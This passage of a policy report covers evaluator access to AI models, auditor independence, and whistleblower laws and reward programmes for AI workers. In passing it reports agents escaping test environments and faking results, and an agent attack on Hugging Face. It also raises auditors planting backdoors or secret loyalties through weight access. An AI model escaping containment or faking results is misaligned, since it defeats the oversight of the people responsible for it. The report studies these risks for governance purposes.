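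Hurel and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send the model requests and read its answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information and perhaps the ability to fine-tune the model. White-box access lets the evaluator examine the weights, training data and development records. It probably allows the most accurate assessment, because an evaluator who sees only a model's answers can misidentify why it behaved as it did.

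Their matrix rates how much each kind of access would contribute to different security risks. A high rating means an attack would be much harder without that access. The table shows part of the matrix, with a dash where no rating applies.

| What the evaluator can reach | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | Medium | – | High | Low |
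| Weights and other internals, to read | High | – | Medium | High |
| Weights and other internals, to change | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | Medium | Low | High |
| Test data and results | – | Low | Medium | High |
| The computers that run the model | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

Even black-box access carries some risk, since a competitor could use many of the model's answers to train an imitation. The ability to change the weights is the most dangerous kind of access, because an intruder could plant a backdoor that affects every later user. Access can therefore contribute to concentration of power as well as theft, since an auditor looking for a secret loyalty could be well placed to insert one.

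Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative, and some of the threats are hypothetical. The matrix also covers only the dangers of giving evaluators access, so a developer shouldn't use it alone to decide how much to allow. Refusing access to the weights reduces the risk of theft by an auditor, but it could leave a hidden loyalty undiscovered.

Many of the risks of giving evaluators access have ordinary remedies, such as vetting them, recording their sessions and ending their access automatically when the work is done. To protect the model's weights, a developer can let the auditor's programs examine them on its own computers and release only the results. An auditor would seldom need to change the live model, since it could experiment on a separate copy that the developer later deletes.

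### From public research to confined auditors

Designs for a possible agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development go much further than any current audit. In the most open design, almost all AI research would be public, including code, experiments and training runs, while the model weights and some of the data would stay inside guarded data centres. Anyone could buy computing time there to check a safety claim. A middle design would let American and Chinese auditors work inside the data centres and send out reports that both sides had approved. In the most secretive design, researchers and auditors would have to stay on site and could send nothing out.

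Supporters of openness argue that thousands of outside scientists might catch mistakes that a small group of auditors will miss. Government officials would also no longer have to rely on the companies' own employees for technical advice. The main drawback is that secret projects could copy the published methods. Supporters of the open design, who say they are not security experts, guess that about 67% of new algorithms would leak under it, compared with 47% under the middle design and 14% if nobody could leave. If these guesses are roughly right, the middle design would protect secrets only modestly better than full publication, because researchers who go home at night can remember what they have learned.

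Openness also makes it harder to guard the weights. The open design would limit all outgoing data to about one megabyte a second. At that speed, a thief who used the whole connection could still remove two terabytes of weights in 23 days, so the design would also need checks on what data was leaving.

Confined auditors might see everything and still fail to convince outsiders, who would have to accept their conclusions without the evidence. The Illinois rules resemble a mild version of the middle design, with inspection on the developer's premises followed by a redacted report. This seems a reasonable compromise for ordinary safety claims, provided that a regulator can read the full report. Complete openness would be hard to justify for research on hacking or pathogens, even if it made abuse of power more difficult.

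### Can auditors be independent?

Illinois bans tying auditors' fees to audit results, but the developer still has financial influence because it could replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the next year. An auditor that charges $3 million a year and hopes to keep a client for ten years has $30 million at stake, although no single payment depends on its findings. The act also doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an auditor could sell the same developer other services.

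Since 2002, American law has limited similar conflicts in financial auditing by barring auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit, and by requiring the partner in charge to change every five years. Illinois has neither rule for AI auditors. It could go further and choose the auditor itself, perhaps from the organisations that California approves, and pay for the work from a fund that all large developers contribute to. A fixed term of several years would stop a developer from dismissing an auditor for a critical report. But the state could choose an auditor that shared its political aims, so it should publish the reasons for its choice and let developers object to a conflict of interest.

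METR's experience shows that even an unpaid investigator can depend on a developer. METR says it needs good working relationships with companies and that, while writing the report, it considered whether criticism might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. It stands by its conclusions, and its openness about this pressure makes them more credible. But an investigator with a legal right of access would not need to worry about being invited back.

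Few people can do this work. Hurel and colleagues name Apollo Research, METR, Irregular and AVERI among the main independent organisations and describe the field as nascent. Three people spent six days (18 person-days) at OpenAI studying about a week of one incident. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. Studying each as closely would take nearly 800 person-days on site, though many were probably simpler. If six companies must all hire auditors by the end of December, some may turn to large accounting firms, which know how to check internal controls but may have few staff who can test a model.

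Auditors and AI developers need the same skills, which few other employers need, so people are likely to move between them. Someone who has worked at a developer knows where problems might be hidden, but may still own its shares or have friends there. An auditor who hopes for a job at the company may hesitate to embarrass it. Illinois requires the audit report to list the people involved and disclose their conflicts of interest. Requiring auditors to wait before joining a company they have just examined would be a stronger protection. The wait should be short, perhaps a year, because a long one would discourage good candidates from becoming auditors.

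Government institutes are another source of staff. AISI tested 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and the companies it examines do not pay its salaries. But it still depends on those companies for access to unreleased models, and its government may want to protect a successful industry. Using both a government institute and a private auditor would be safer, since neither would have to rely on the other's judgment.

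Even a well-paid, independent auditor has to know what to ask for. METR spoke to nine OpenAI researchers, who helped explain how the data had been assembled. If managers have left out a log, the auditor may learn of it fastest through a private conversation with an employee who knows about it, but that employee would be taking a risk by speaking.

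## Legal protection for whistleblowers

The law may not protect an employee who tells an outside auditor about a missing log. Laws against retaliation usually list the people to whom a worker may report, and neither SB 53 nor the main federal bill names outside auditors. A court might still accept an auditor whom the company had hired to investigate. Most of these laws also protect only reports of illegal acts, and many of the dangers that AI workers see are legal.

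### Dangers that break no law

In the United States, whistleblower protection depends on the worker's industry and the subject of the report. An employee of a listed company may be protected under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act if her report concerns securities or shareholder fraud, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. Smulison's *The Future of AI Regulation* points out that workers in nuclear energy and aviation have clear protections, but people who work on AI do not. Smulison writes for the National Whistleblower Center, which campaigns for a federal law to protect AI whistleblowers.

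*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) uses the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as an example. If an employee had realised beforehand that the agents could escape their test environment and had warned a government agency, she might have been right about the danger but unable to name a law that OpenAI was breaking. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only when government employees make them.

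The terms on which people leave AI companies can also keep them quiet. Developers pay staff partly in shares that become theirs, or vest, over several years, and anyone who leaves early loses the unvested ones. Until 2024, departing OpenAI employees could also lose their vested shares if they refused to promise never to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign although he had nearly $2 million at stake. OpenAI dropped this condition after press coverage.

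In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to drop any ban on criticism about risks, give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body, allow open criticism as long as it protected trade secrets, and not punish people who went public after other routes had failed. Companies could adopt these commitments voluntarily but later abandon them, which is one reason to put the protections into law.

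The experts who advised Governor Newsom addressed the same gap in their 2025 report. They treated whistleblower protection as part of transparency and suggested that lawmakers consider protecting good-faith reports of risks that break no law. They also asked whether to protect contractors as well as employees. SB 53 partly followed the suggestion by covering some dangers that break no law, but it does not protect contractors.

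### The parts of a protection law

A whistleblower may go unprotected because the law does not cover her job, the kind of danger she reported or the person she told. Even if it covers all three, she may be unable to prove that her employer dismissed her for reporting.

The table compares three laws on these points. The first, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), is still a bill. The third, the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive, has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and each EU country applies it through its own legislation.

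| Part | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | SB 53 | EU directive, for breaches of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Employees of frontier developers who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors, trainees, shareholders and job applicants |
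| Subjects | Security lapses that could let someone obtain state-of-the-art AI, breaches of federal law involving AI, and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, and violations of SB 53's transparency rules | Actual or likely breaches, and attempts to hide them |
| Belief | Reasonable belief | Reasonable cause to believe | Reasonable grounds to believe the information is true |
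| Who may receive the report | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, supervisors and colleagues with power to act | California's attorney general, federal authorities, supervisors and covered colleagues with power to act | Internal channels and public authorities, and the public in limited cases |
| Anonymity | No provision | An anonymous internal channel at large developers | Authorities must keep names confidential, and each country decides whether they must accept anonymous reports |
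| Remedies | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal costs | Court orders against retaliation, and legal fees | Compensation and interim relief under national law |
| Burden of proof | The worker shows that the report contributed to her treatment, and the employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway | The same | The worker shows that she reported and then suffered harm, and the employer must prove that it had other, justified reasons |
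| Can a contract waive the right? | No, and an arbitration clause cannot either | Developers may not use contracts to prevent protected reports | No, and an arbitration clause cannot either |

The EU directive protects the widest range of people, but only when they report a breach of EU law. SB 53 also covers dangers that break no law, but only extreme ones, and it protects only a small group of employees who report them. The federal bill would protect more people than SB 53 and cover more kinds of danger. It would apply to any employer, so it would protect a nurse who reported a dangerous AI system that her hospital had bought. It also mentions national security, which SB 53's danger provision leaves out.

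All three laws protect whistleblowers who are honestly mistaken. Luskin explains in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that under the federal bill, a whistleblower would not have to prove that anyone had broken the law. This is sensible, because an employee often sees only part of what is happening and cannot demand to see the rest. If the law protected only accurate reports, she would have to investigate her employer before she could safely report anything.

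Employees need to be able to report concerns outside their company because managers may ignore a warning. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a New York Times report from that month that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing so that releases would stay on schedule. An employee who suspects that a company is helping the president to abuse power also needs someone outside the executive branch to tell. The federal bill lets her tell any member of Congress, including one from the opposition.

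Neither law would give American workers much protection for telling a journalist. The EU directive protects public disclosure if the danger is imminent, if the authorities seem likely to cover up the problem or expose the whistleblower to retaliation, or if they have failed to act in time, usually within three months. Former employees can still speak publicly in general terms, as Jacob Coxon did when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". But regulators usually need confidential facts about a company's models rather than opinions about the company.

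Under the bill, a worker would have 90 days to complain to the Labor Department, because the bill borrows the complaint procedure of an aviation law. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes a six-year period for claims, but that period applies to lawsuits, which a worker could file only after complaining to the department and waiting 180 days without a final decision. An engineer who spent four months looking for a lawyer before complaining could therefore lose her claim. Congress could avoid this by writing a longer deadline for complaints into the bill.

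### Proving why someone lost her job

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company said her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. The timing is consistent with both retaliation and the company's account. Outsiders can't settle the question because the best evidence would be internal emails and the records of any investigation.

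The burden of proof decides who loses when the evidence is this unclear. Suppose a judge finds that a worker's report contributed to her dismissal, but thinks there is a 60% chance the company would have dismissed her anyway for misconduct. The company wins if it has to show only that this is more likely than not. It would lose under SB 53 and the federal bill, which require clear and convincing evidence, because that standard demands much more certainty than 60%.

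This rule favours the side with less access to the evidence, which seems right. It will also make some companies compensate people they would have dismissed anyway. A manager with a genuine complaint about a whistleblower should therefore record it when it arises and treat the whistleblower as the company has treated others accused of the same thing.

The burden of proof matters only if the law covers the subject of the whistleblower's report. A child-safety concern would probably fail under SB 53's danger provision, which requires a possible catastrophe with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Under the federal bill, someone who warned that a chatbot was encouraging self-harm could argue that her employer had failed to respond to a danger to public health.

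Even a worker who wins may not recover everything, because the bill does not mention shares. For example, an engineer might earn a salary of $300,000 and another $500,000 a year in vesting shares. If she wins her case two years after her dismissal, she has by then lost $1.6 million, $1 million of it in shares. If back pay means salary alone, doubling it gives her $1.2 million. She is still $400,000 short unless she recovers the shares as damages, and the gap could be much larger if the shares have risen since her dismissal. The bill allows compensatory damages, so a court might well include the shares, but a provision requiring the employer to restore them would remove the doubt.

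The bill would protect employees even after they leave, since it bans discrimination in the terms of "post-employment" as well as employment. This could help former staff of a private company, who often need its permission to sell their shares. The bill's ban on waivers would also prevent a company from using an exit agreement to take away the right to report. According to the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), the sponsors gave such agreements as a main reason for the bill, arguing that they discourage people from approaching the government. An agreement could still stop a former employee from criticising the company in public.

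### New York and Illinois

The frontier AI laws of New York and Illinois help whistleblowers mainly by creating legal duties for developers. Once New York's RAISE Act takes effect, a large developer that hides a serious incident will be breaking the law. An employee who reports this will be reporting an illegal act, and ordinary whistleblower laws protect such reports. The annual audits in Illinois will have the same effect, because misleading an auditor could breach the state's rules.

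New York and Illinois also have general whistleblower laws that go further than California's. Most state laws protect only reports of legal violations, and Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception. New York's law protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if nobody has broken a law, and it covers former employees and contractors. Illinois extended its law to such dangers in 2025. An AI worker in Chicago or New York City may therefore have better protection than one in San Francisco, where most of the leading developers are based.

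New York's attorney general, Letitia James, has invited workers who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to file confidential complaints through a secure online portal, according to a legal alert on Mondaq. She can already use the state's data-security law and the federal law against hacking, and from January 2027 she can sue developers that violate the RAISE Act.

The portal gives workers a place to report but does not protect their jobs. James can do less about conduct that is unsafe but legal, although she could warn the company or pass the information to legislators. The Mondaq alert advises companies to check their internal reporting channels and train managers not to retaliate, which could help employees who never use the portal.

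### An engineer outside the safety team

Applying these laws to the same hypothetical case shows how they differ. An engineer in California builds the billing system for a large frontier developer and notices charges from a model she has never heard of. A colleague tells her that it is the company's best model at hacking, that only two executives can use it, and that the safety team does not receive its logs. She has no evidence of what the executives are doing with it.

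There may be an innocent explanation, since restricting a dangerous model to very few people is normal security practice, and Ee and colleagues recommend denying access by default for the most dangerous skills. The missing logs and the secrecy within the company are more worrying because they would prevent anyone from checking the two executives. This is the kind of exclusive access that Forethought fears, and only someone inside the company could discover it at this stage.

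SB 53's own whistleblower rules do not protect her, because she works on billing and is not responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to the bill narrowed eligibility. The narrow definition is poorly suited to this danger, because two executives who wanted to hide a model would hide it from the safety team first, and the people most likely to find traces of it work on billing, data centres or office computers.

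She could tell a friend on the safety team, who does qualify. But the friend would have to believe that the company was creating a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 counts a cyberattack as such a risk only if the model acts without meaningful human supervision. Two executives who direct the attack are supervising the model, so even a plan to break into a power grid might not count.

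The friend would have a better case if the company had broken its own safety framework, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If the company's framework requires a safety review before any internal use of a model with strong hacking skills, and the company skipped the review, it has violated the act. The friend may report that to the attorney general or through the company's anonymous channel. The company would have to update her monthly on its investigation and report every quarter to its officers and directors, except any she had accused.

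California's general labour law would also protect the engineer in this case. It covers any employee who tells a government agency, a supervisor or a colleague with power to investigate about what she reasonably believes to be a violation of law. Her protection therefore depends on the wording of the framework, which her employer wrote. If the framework says only that the company "may consider" a review, she has no violation to report.

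The federal bill would protect her better, because it would cover her whatever her job. Exclusive access is not itself a violation of federal law, so she would probably have to argue that the company had failed to respond to a danger to national security. The company could reply that her fear was speculative, since she knew who could use the model but not how they were using it. A court might find that the missing logs made her belief reasonable, but she couldn't be sure of this when deciding whether to report. She would be much safer if she had also seen the model attacking a government network, because she could then report an apparent breach of the hacking laws.

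If she worked in the company's Dublin office instead, the EU directive would protect her as a worker if she had reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of EU law. The company could argue that the AI Act does not apply because it had never put the model on the market or used it for anything it sold in Europe. Her case would be stronger if the same model also helped to run a European service, because the company would then have to assess and reduce the model's serious risks. She could use the AI Office's encrypted reporting tool, which lets people exchange messages with officials anonymously.

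In New York, she could report a danger to public health or safety without finding a violation. She would need to connect the hacking model to something like hospitals or water supplies, because the state's law does not mention national security. She would normally have to make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before going to a public body, unless, for example, she reasonably believed that a supervisor would destroy evidence. That exception could apply if her own manager reported to one of the two executives.

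Anonymity would do little for her in any of these places. If only five people can see the billing record, the executives would have few suspects. Reporting anonymously could also weaken a later retaliation claim, because she would usually have to show that her employer knew or suspected that she was the source. A confidential report, in which the authority knows her name but the company does not, gives her a dated record to use if the company identifies and punishes her.

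A simple amendment would protect her in all these cases. Legislators could make secret or unlogged use of a dangerous model reportable, along with attempts to hide a model from the people responsible for overseeing it, and protect anyone who learns of either through work. She would only have to report what she had seen, and an investigator could find out whether the executives had a good explanation.

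### The federal bill in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with senators from both parties. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced a matching bill in the House. According to the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, the Senate version went to the committee on health, education and labour, and 22 groups sent its chairman a letter of support.

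In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips the usual debate and vote but fails if a single senator objects. The attempt did not produce a law, and Legal 500 described the bill as still pending on 5 November. Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September, but it is unclear whether Grassley's was one of them. The National Whistleblower Center called the bill "pending house approval" in October, but the House also has its own version, so this does not establish that the Senate had passed Grassley's.

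In June, Grassley and his Democratic co-sponsor, Chris Coons, had already proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress regards as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the protections' best chance of getting a vote. The long AI draft that Obernolte and Lori Trahan released that month also contained whistleblower protections. If none of these measures passes before the new Congress meets in January, the sponsors will have to start again.

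This bill has supporters in both parties and would not override stronger state protections, which sets it apart from the dispute over state disclosure laws. It would cost the government little, since it would create no new regulator and pay no rewards. Its failure so far probably reflects how hard it is to get any AI bill through Congress more than strong opposition to protecting whistleblowers.

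### The costs of protection

Whistleblowers may reveal secrets that competitors or foreign governments want. The American laws reduce this risk by protecting reports to authorities and managers rather than to the public, but a report can still leak from the office that receives it. The federal bill would let an employee report to any of the 535 members of Congress, many of whom have no staff who can store technical secrets safely. The employee can usually reduce the risk by leaving out details the recipient does not need. For instance, the billing engineer could tell a senator that a hidden hacking model exists, without describing any of the flaws it has found.

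Trade secrets also create a legal risk for whistleblowers. Since 2016, U.S. federal law has given people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. It does not mention reports of dangers that break no law. The U.S. Senate bill would stop an employer from punishing someone at work for such a report, but it protects only "lawful" acts and does not expressly prevent a lawsuit over trade secrets. Extending the 2016 immunity to every report that the bill protects would close this gap. The EU directive already treats disclosures that meet its conditions as lawful under trade-secret rules.

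Mistaken reports take time to investigate. Suppose that each year at a large company, ten employees notice a real danger and 50 others wrongly suspect one. If a fifth of each group reports without protection, investigators receive two accurate reports and ten mistaken ones. If protection raises the share to three-fifths, they receive six accurate reports and 30 mistaken ones. Five in six reports are still mistaken, but there are 24 more to check. If a first check of each report takes two people one day, the extra reports add 48 person-days of work and reveal four more real dangers. That work would be well worth doing if even one of the four was serious. But an agency with three technical staff might struggle if several companies produced reports at this rate, so it would need a quick way to sort them.

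Malicious reports are harder to deter without discouraging honest ones. An employee who expects to lose his job might report a vague danger so that his dismissal looks like retaliation. The reasonable-belief test gives him no protection if he knows the report is false. The EU directive also requires countries to penalise knowingly false reports. The American bill borrows a weaker penalty from the aviation procedure, under which the Labor Department can make someone who complains in bad faith pay up to $1,000 of the employer's legal fees. A much larger penalty would probably discourage more honest workers than liars, because an honest worker cannot be certain officials will believe her.

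Protection could also make people inside a company more guarded. Safety teams have to imagine terrible uses of a model before they can prevent them, and a memo about poisoning a city's water could alarm someone who did not know its purpose. If managers expect any such memo to reach a regulator, they may put less in writing or invite fewer people to meetings, which would leave fewer employees able to notice real abuse. A good internal channel can reduce this problem, because a worried colleague can ask about the memo before reporting it outside the company. Regulators could help by treating a frank discussion of risks as evidence of care, not as an admission of wrongdoing.

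These laws help least with classified work, although a military or intelligence project might be a good place to hide preparations for a coup. The EU directive does not affect national rules on classified information. The U.S. Senate bill protects only lawful acts, so it would not protect an engineer who gave classified details to a senator's aide who had no security clearance. Existing law lets people who work for the intelligence agencies take an urgent concern to an inspector general, an official who investigates wrongdoing inside the government, and through that official to the congressional intelligence committees. But the president can dismiss inspectors general, and Trump removed more than a dozen in January 2025. Congress could instead let staff with clearance speak directly to designated committee members from both parties, in a secure room and without first telling anyone in the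 executive branch.

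## Evidence on whether whistleblower programmes work

A whistleblower programme is an office that receives and investigates reports about an industry, and offers the people who make them protection, money or both. Laws against retaliation are based on the assumption that employees who fear for their jobs will report more once they have legal protection. Most research on whether this is true comes from finance and health care, where some American programmes also pay for information.

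### Thirty people who spoke up

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) examined 30 past whistleblowers to advise governments that might set up such an office. They picked the cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers on Wikipedia and at the Government Accountability Project, a Washington group that works with whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020, cover 15 industries and are mostly American. They spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, reading interviews, news reports and academic papers. They recorded 58 items about the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing, how the report was made and the person's motives. Where the evidence was thin, they left the item blank, so many of their results are ranges.

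The average whistleblower was 45. At least 90% were insiders, and about four-fifths of those were executives or mid-level employees. Fraud and safety violations were the most common subjects. Half of the whistleblowers first told someone inside the organisation, but at least 83% had gone outside it by the time of their last report.

The table gives the number of cases in which each motive or deterrent was present.

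| Factor | Present | Absent | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive: moral concern | 26 | 0 | 4 |
| Motive: a grudge | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Motive: money | 8 | 22 | 0 |
| Motive: protection or anonymity | 8 | 19 | 3 |
| Deterrent: loss of social standing | 14 | 7 | 9 |
| Deterrent: fear of retaliation | 13 | 5 | 12 |
| Deterrent: doubt that anyone would act | 12 | 5 | 13 |
| Deterrent: legal trouble | 5 | 12 | 13 |

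Only four of the 30 whistleblowers reported through a legal process that could have paid them, so the low figure for money is weak evidence of how well rewards work. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, 20% to 30% were unjustly dismissed, and four received death threats. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of about half and helped those of 17% to 30%.

Everyone in this set reported, so it offers limited evidence about why people report. At least 87% had moral motives, but if colleagues who kept quiet were just as likely to think the conduct was wrong, moral motives would not explain why some people reported and others did not. The figures for deterrents are probably too low, because they include the 13 people who reported despite fearing retaliation but not those whom fear silenced. Beri and Baker also looked at colleagues who stayed silent, but found the information too patchy to publish.

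Famous cases are also unusual. Only four of the 30 sought anonymity, perhaps because anonymous whistleblowers seldom become famous. The set is also so small that, even if it were a random sample, 17 cases of retaliation out of 30 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 39% to 73%.

Beri and Baker make ten recommendations for an AI whistleblower office. Whistleblowers should receive a large share of any penalty, and penalties should outweigh what a company expects to gain by breaking the law. The law should ban retaliation, and people threatened with violence should get witness protection. The office should accept anonymous tips, secure its computers against anyone looking for whistleblowers' names, and have enough staff and money to process the tips it receives. It should also advertise itself, build trust through public endorsements, and advise people who are unsure whether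 they have seen a violation.

The 30 cases support Beri and Baker's advice on protection better than their advice on money, which they base mainly on economic theory, experiments and the record of existing programmes.

### Do rewards bring more fraud to light?

The oldest American reward law, the False Claims Act of 1863, lets a private person sue a company that has defrauded the government. If the suit succeeds, the person usually keeps 15% to 30% of the money recovered.

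*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, using about 800 news articles on each to find out who had first exposed it. Employees had exposed 17%, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills and rewards for whistleblowers are therefore more likely, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, against 14% in other industries.

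The gap remained after Dyck and colleagues adjusted for other differences between industries, though health care may differ in ways they could not measure. Their data also leaves out undiscovered frauds.

Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, come closer to isolating the effect of financial rewards. They studied more than 5,000 False Claims Act suits filed between 1994 and 2012, when three appeals-court decisions increased the rewards whistleblowers could expect, but only in the districts under those courts. Comparing these districts with others before and after the decisions, they found that higher rewards led to 6.9% more suits.

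This effect is modest, but the rewards were already generous before the decisions. It is the effect of increasing a reward, whereas the comparison between health care and other industries comes closer to measuring the effect of having a reward at all.

### From a tip to a payment

The SEC's programme, which began in 2011, is the usual model for proposals about AI. Suppose an accountant discovers that her company has faked sales. To qualify for an award, she must send the SEC a tip before officials approach her, and she can remain anonymous by sending it through a lawyer. If she goes to a journalist first and the SEC contacts her after reading the article, she can't get an award because her information no longer counts as voluntary (Schepis, 2025).

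If the SEC imposes penalties of more than $1 million, it publishes a notice, and the whistleblower has 90 days to claim an award. If officials decide that her information led them to open the case or contributed significantly to it, she receives 10% to 30% of the money collected. For a $20 million penalty paid in full, that would be $2 million to $6 million.

Few tips lead to awards. In the 2024 financial year, the SEC received about 24,980 tips and gave awards to 47 people, or roughly one award for every 530 tips. Most of the awards were for tips from earlier years, so this ratio is only a rough guide to a whistleblower's chances. By the end of 2024, the programme had paid out more than $2.2 billion, according to Jochnowitz, Singer and Birjandi, who work for a law firm that represents whistleblowers.

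A programme can also deter misconduct, but this effect is difficult to measure for the SEC's programme because its rewards became available for all listed companies at about the same time. Some states, however, already paid for reports of fraud at companies in which their pension funds had invested, so the SEC programme changed less for those companies. *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) compared them with other companies and estimated that the programme reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12% to 22%, depending on the method of calculation, as Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?* reports.

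An earlier thesis by Lee found that exposure to the state laws reduced the probability of accounting fraud by 7%. *Do Corporate Whistleblower Laws Deter Accounting Fraud?*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that companies took two to three years to respond. An AI programme might therefore look like a failure if legislators judged it after a year. The SEC programme introduced rewards and new protections together, so its results don't show how much of the effect came from the rewards.

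### Where no fine is due

A whistleblower who is paid a share of the fine receives little if the fine is small and nothing if the conduct is legal. The table applies the SEC's award percentages to the maximum penalties under the main AI disclosure rules, for the earlier example of a company with $20 billion in annual revenue.

| Violation | Maximum penalty | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One violation of SB 53 | $1 million | $100,000 | $300,000 |
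| A repeat violation of the RAISE Act | $3 million | $300,000 | $900,000 |
| A violation of the FRONTIER Act (a bill) lasting a year | $365 million | $36.5 million | $109.5 million |
| A violation of the EU's AI Act | $600 million | $60 million | $180 million |

A $300,000 reward from a single $1 million fine would not be very tempting to an engineer who would lose $500,000 a year in unvested shares by reporting. Under the SEC's rules she would get nothing, because the SEC pays rewards only when penalties exceed $1 million. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would not provide rewards.

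When a whistleblower's reward is a percentage of the fine, raising fines does not help if the company has broken no rule. A billing engineer who reported a secret hacking model that only two executives could use might get nothing for this reason. The most useful warnings about AI might also come before any harm, when a regulator would be more likely to order a correction than to impose a large penalty, so a percentage reward would probably pay less for them than for reporting a disaster after it has happened.

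Alternatively, a public fund could make a fixed payment whenever an investigator confirmed a serious danger, whether or not it was illegal. The amount could depend on the income and shares the whistleblower had lost. Beri and Baker cite economic research that supports larger rewards when whistleblowers stand to lose more by reporting, and in AI they can lose a great deal. They also warn that a reward should be smaller than the penalty, because otherwise a company and an employee could stage a violation and split the profit. If there were no penalty, only the investigator could prevent this. Officials would also have to decide which dangers were serious, which is harder than calculating a percentage.

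Rewards may also attract reports about the wrong things. Jochnowitz and colleagues analysed about 3,149 SEC enforcement actions from 2011 to 2025. Cases involving poor record-keeping accounted for roughly 60% of the penalties, and those involving insider trading for 1.2%. The researchers suspect that tips steer the SEC towards offences that leave a paper trail inside a company. But the SEC does not disclose which cases began with a tip, and some offences may simply be more common or carry larger fines. If the same happened in AI, a whistleblower office might receive many reports of missing safety documents and few of AI systems with secret loyalties.

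### The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act

Whistleblower rewards fit export controls much better, because smuggling chips is illegal and can lead to large fines. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay people for reporting such violations. This matters for the distribution of compute because China may get many of its chips through smuggling.

Suppose a clerk at a shipping firm in Singapore notices that AI chips bound for Malaysia are going to China. Under the text in the Congressional Record (2026), she could report this to the US Commerce Department even though she is not American. Commerce would have 60 days to decide whether her report was credible and, if so, open an investigation. If it fined the firm $50 million but collected only $40 million, she would receive between $4 million and $12 million. Unlike the SEC's programme, this one would not require a minimum fine for an award, but she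 would get nothing if Commerce seized the chips without fining anyone. The fine would go into a fund that pays for awards and for checking reports.

To discourage bad tips, the bill would pay awards only for information submitted under penalty of perjury, and would let Commerce bar people who repeatedly sent reports that were not credible. Compliance staff and internal auditors normally could not receive awards for information they learned in those jobs, but they could qualify if, for example, they had told the company's compliance chief at least 120 days earlier.

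The Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act without objection on 20 May 2026, after a House committee had approved a similar bill by 43 votes to 1 in April. The Senate's bill then went to the House, where it was awaiting action in late May, according to wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to add three chip measures to the annual defence bill. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act was not among them, and it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first, on its own or as part of another bill.

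Even if the act becomes law, it will not reward someone who reports a dangerous model inside an American company unless the company has also broken export rules.

### Weak tips and bypassed managers

Business groups object that rewards encourage employees to skip their company's own reporting system. The Institute for Legal Reform's *Proposed Amendments to the False Claims Act* (2020) recommends limiting the award to 10% for anyone who sues without first reporting internally, and capping every award at $15 million. The concern is reasonable, because managers can often fix a problem faster than a court can.

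The best available data does not support the concern that larger rewards lead whistleblowers to bypass internal reporting. Dey and colleagues found that larger rewards did not reduce the proportion of whistleblowers who had reported internally before suing. They could not see complaints that companies resolved without a lawsuit, so they may have missed some cases of bypassing. The whistleblowers said that most companies had ignored their concerns and only 6% had opened an internal investigation. People whose employers had listened would have had less reason to sue, so these figures overstate how often internal reporting fails.

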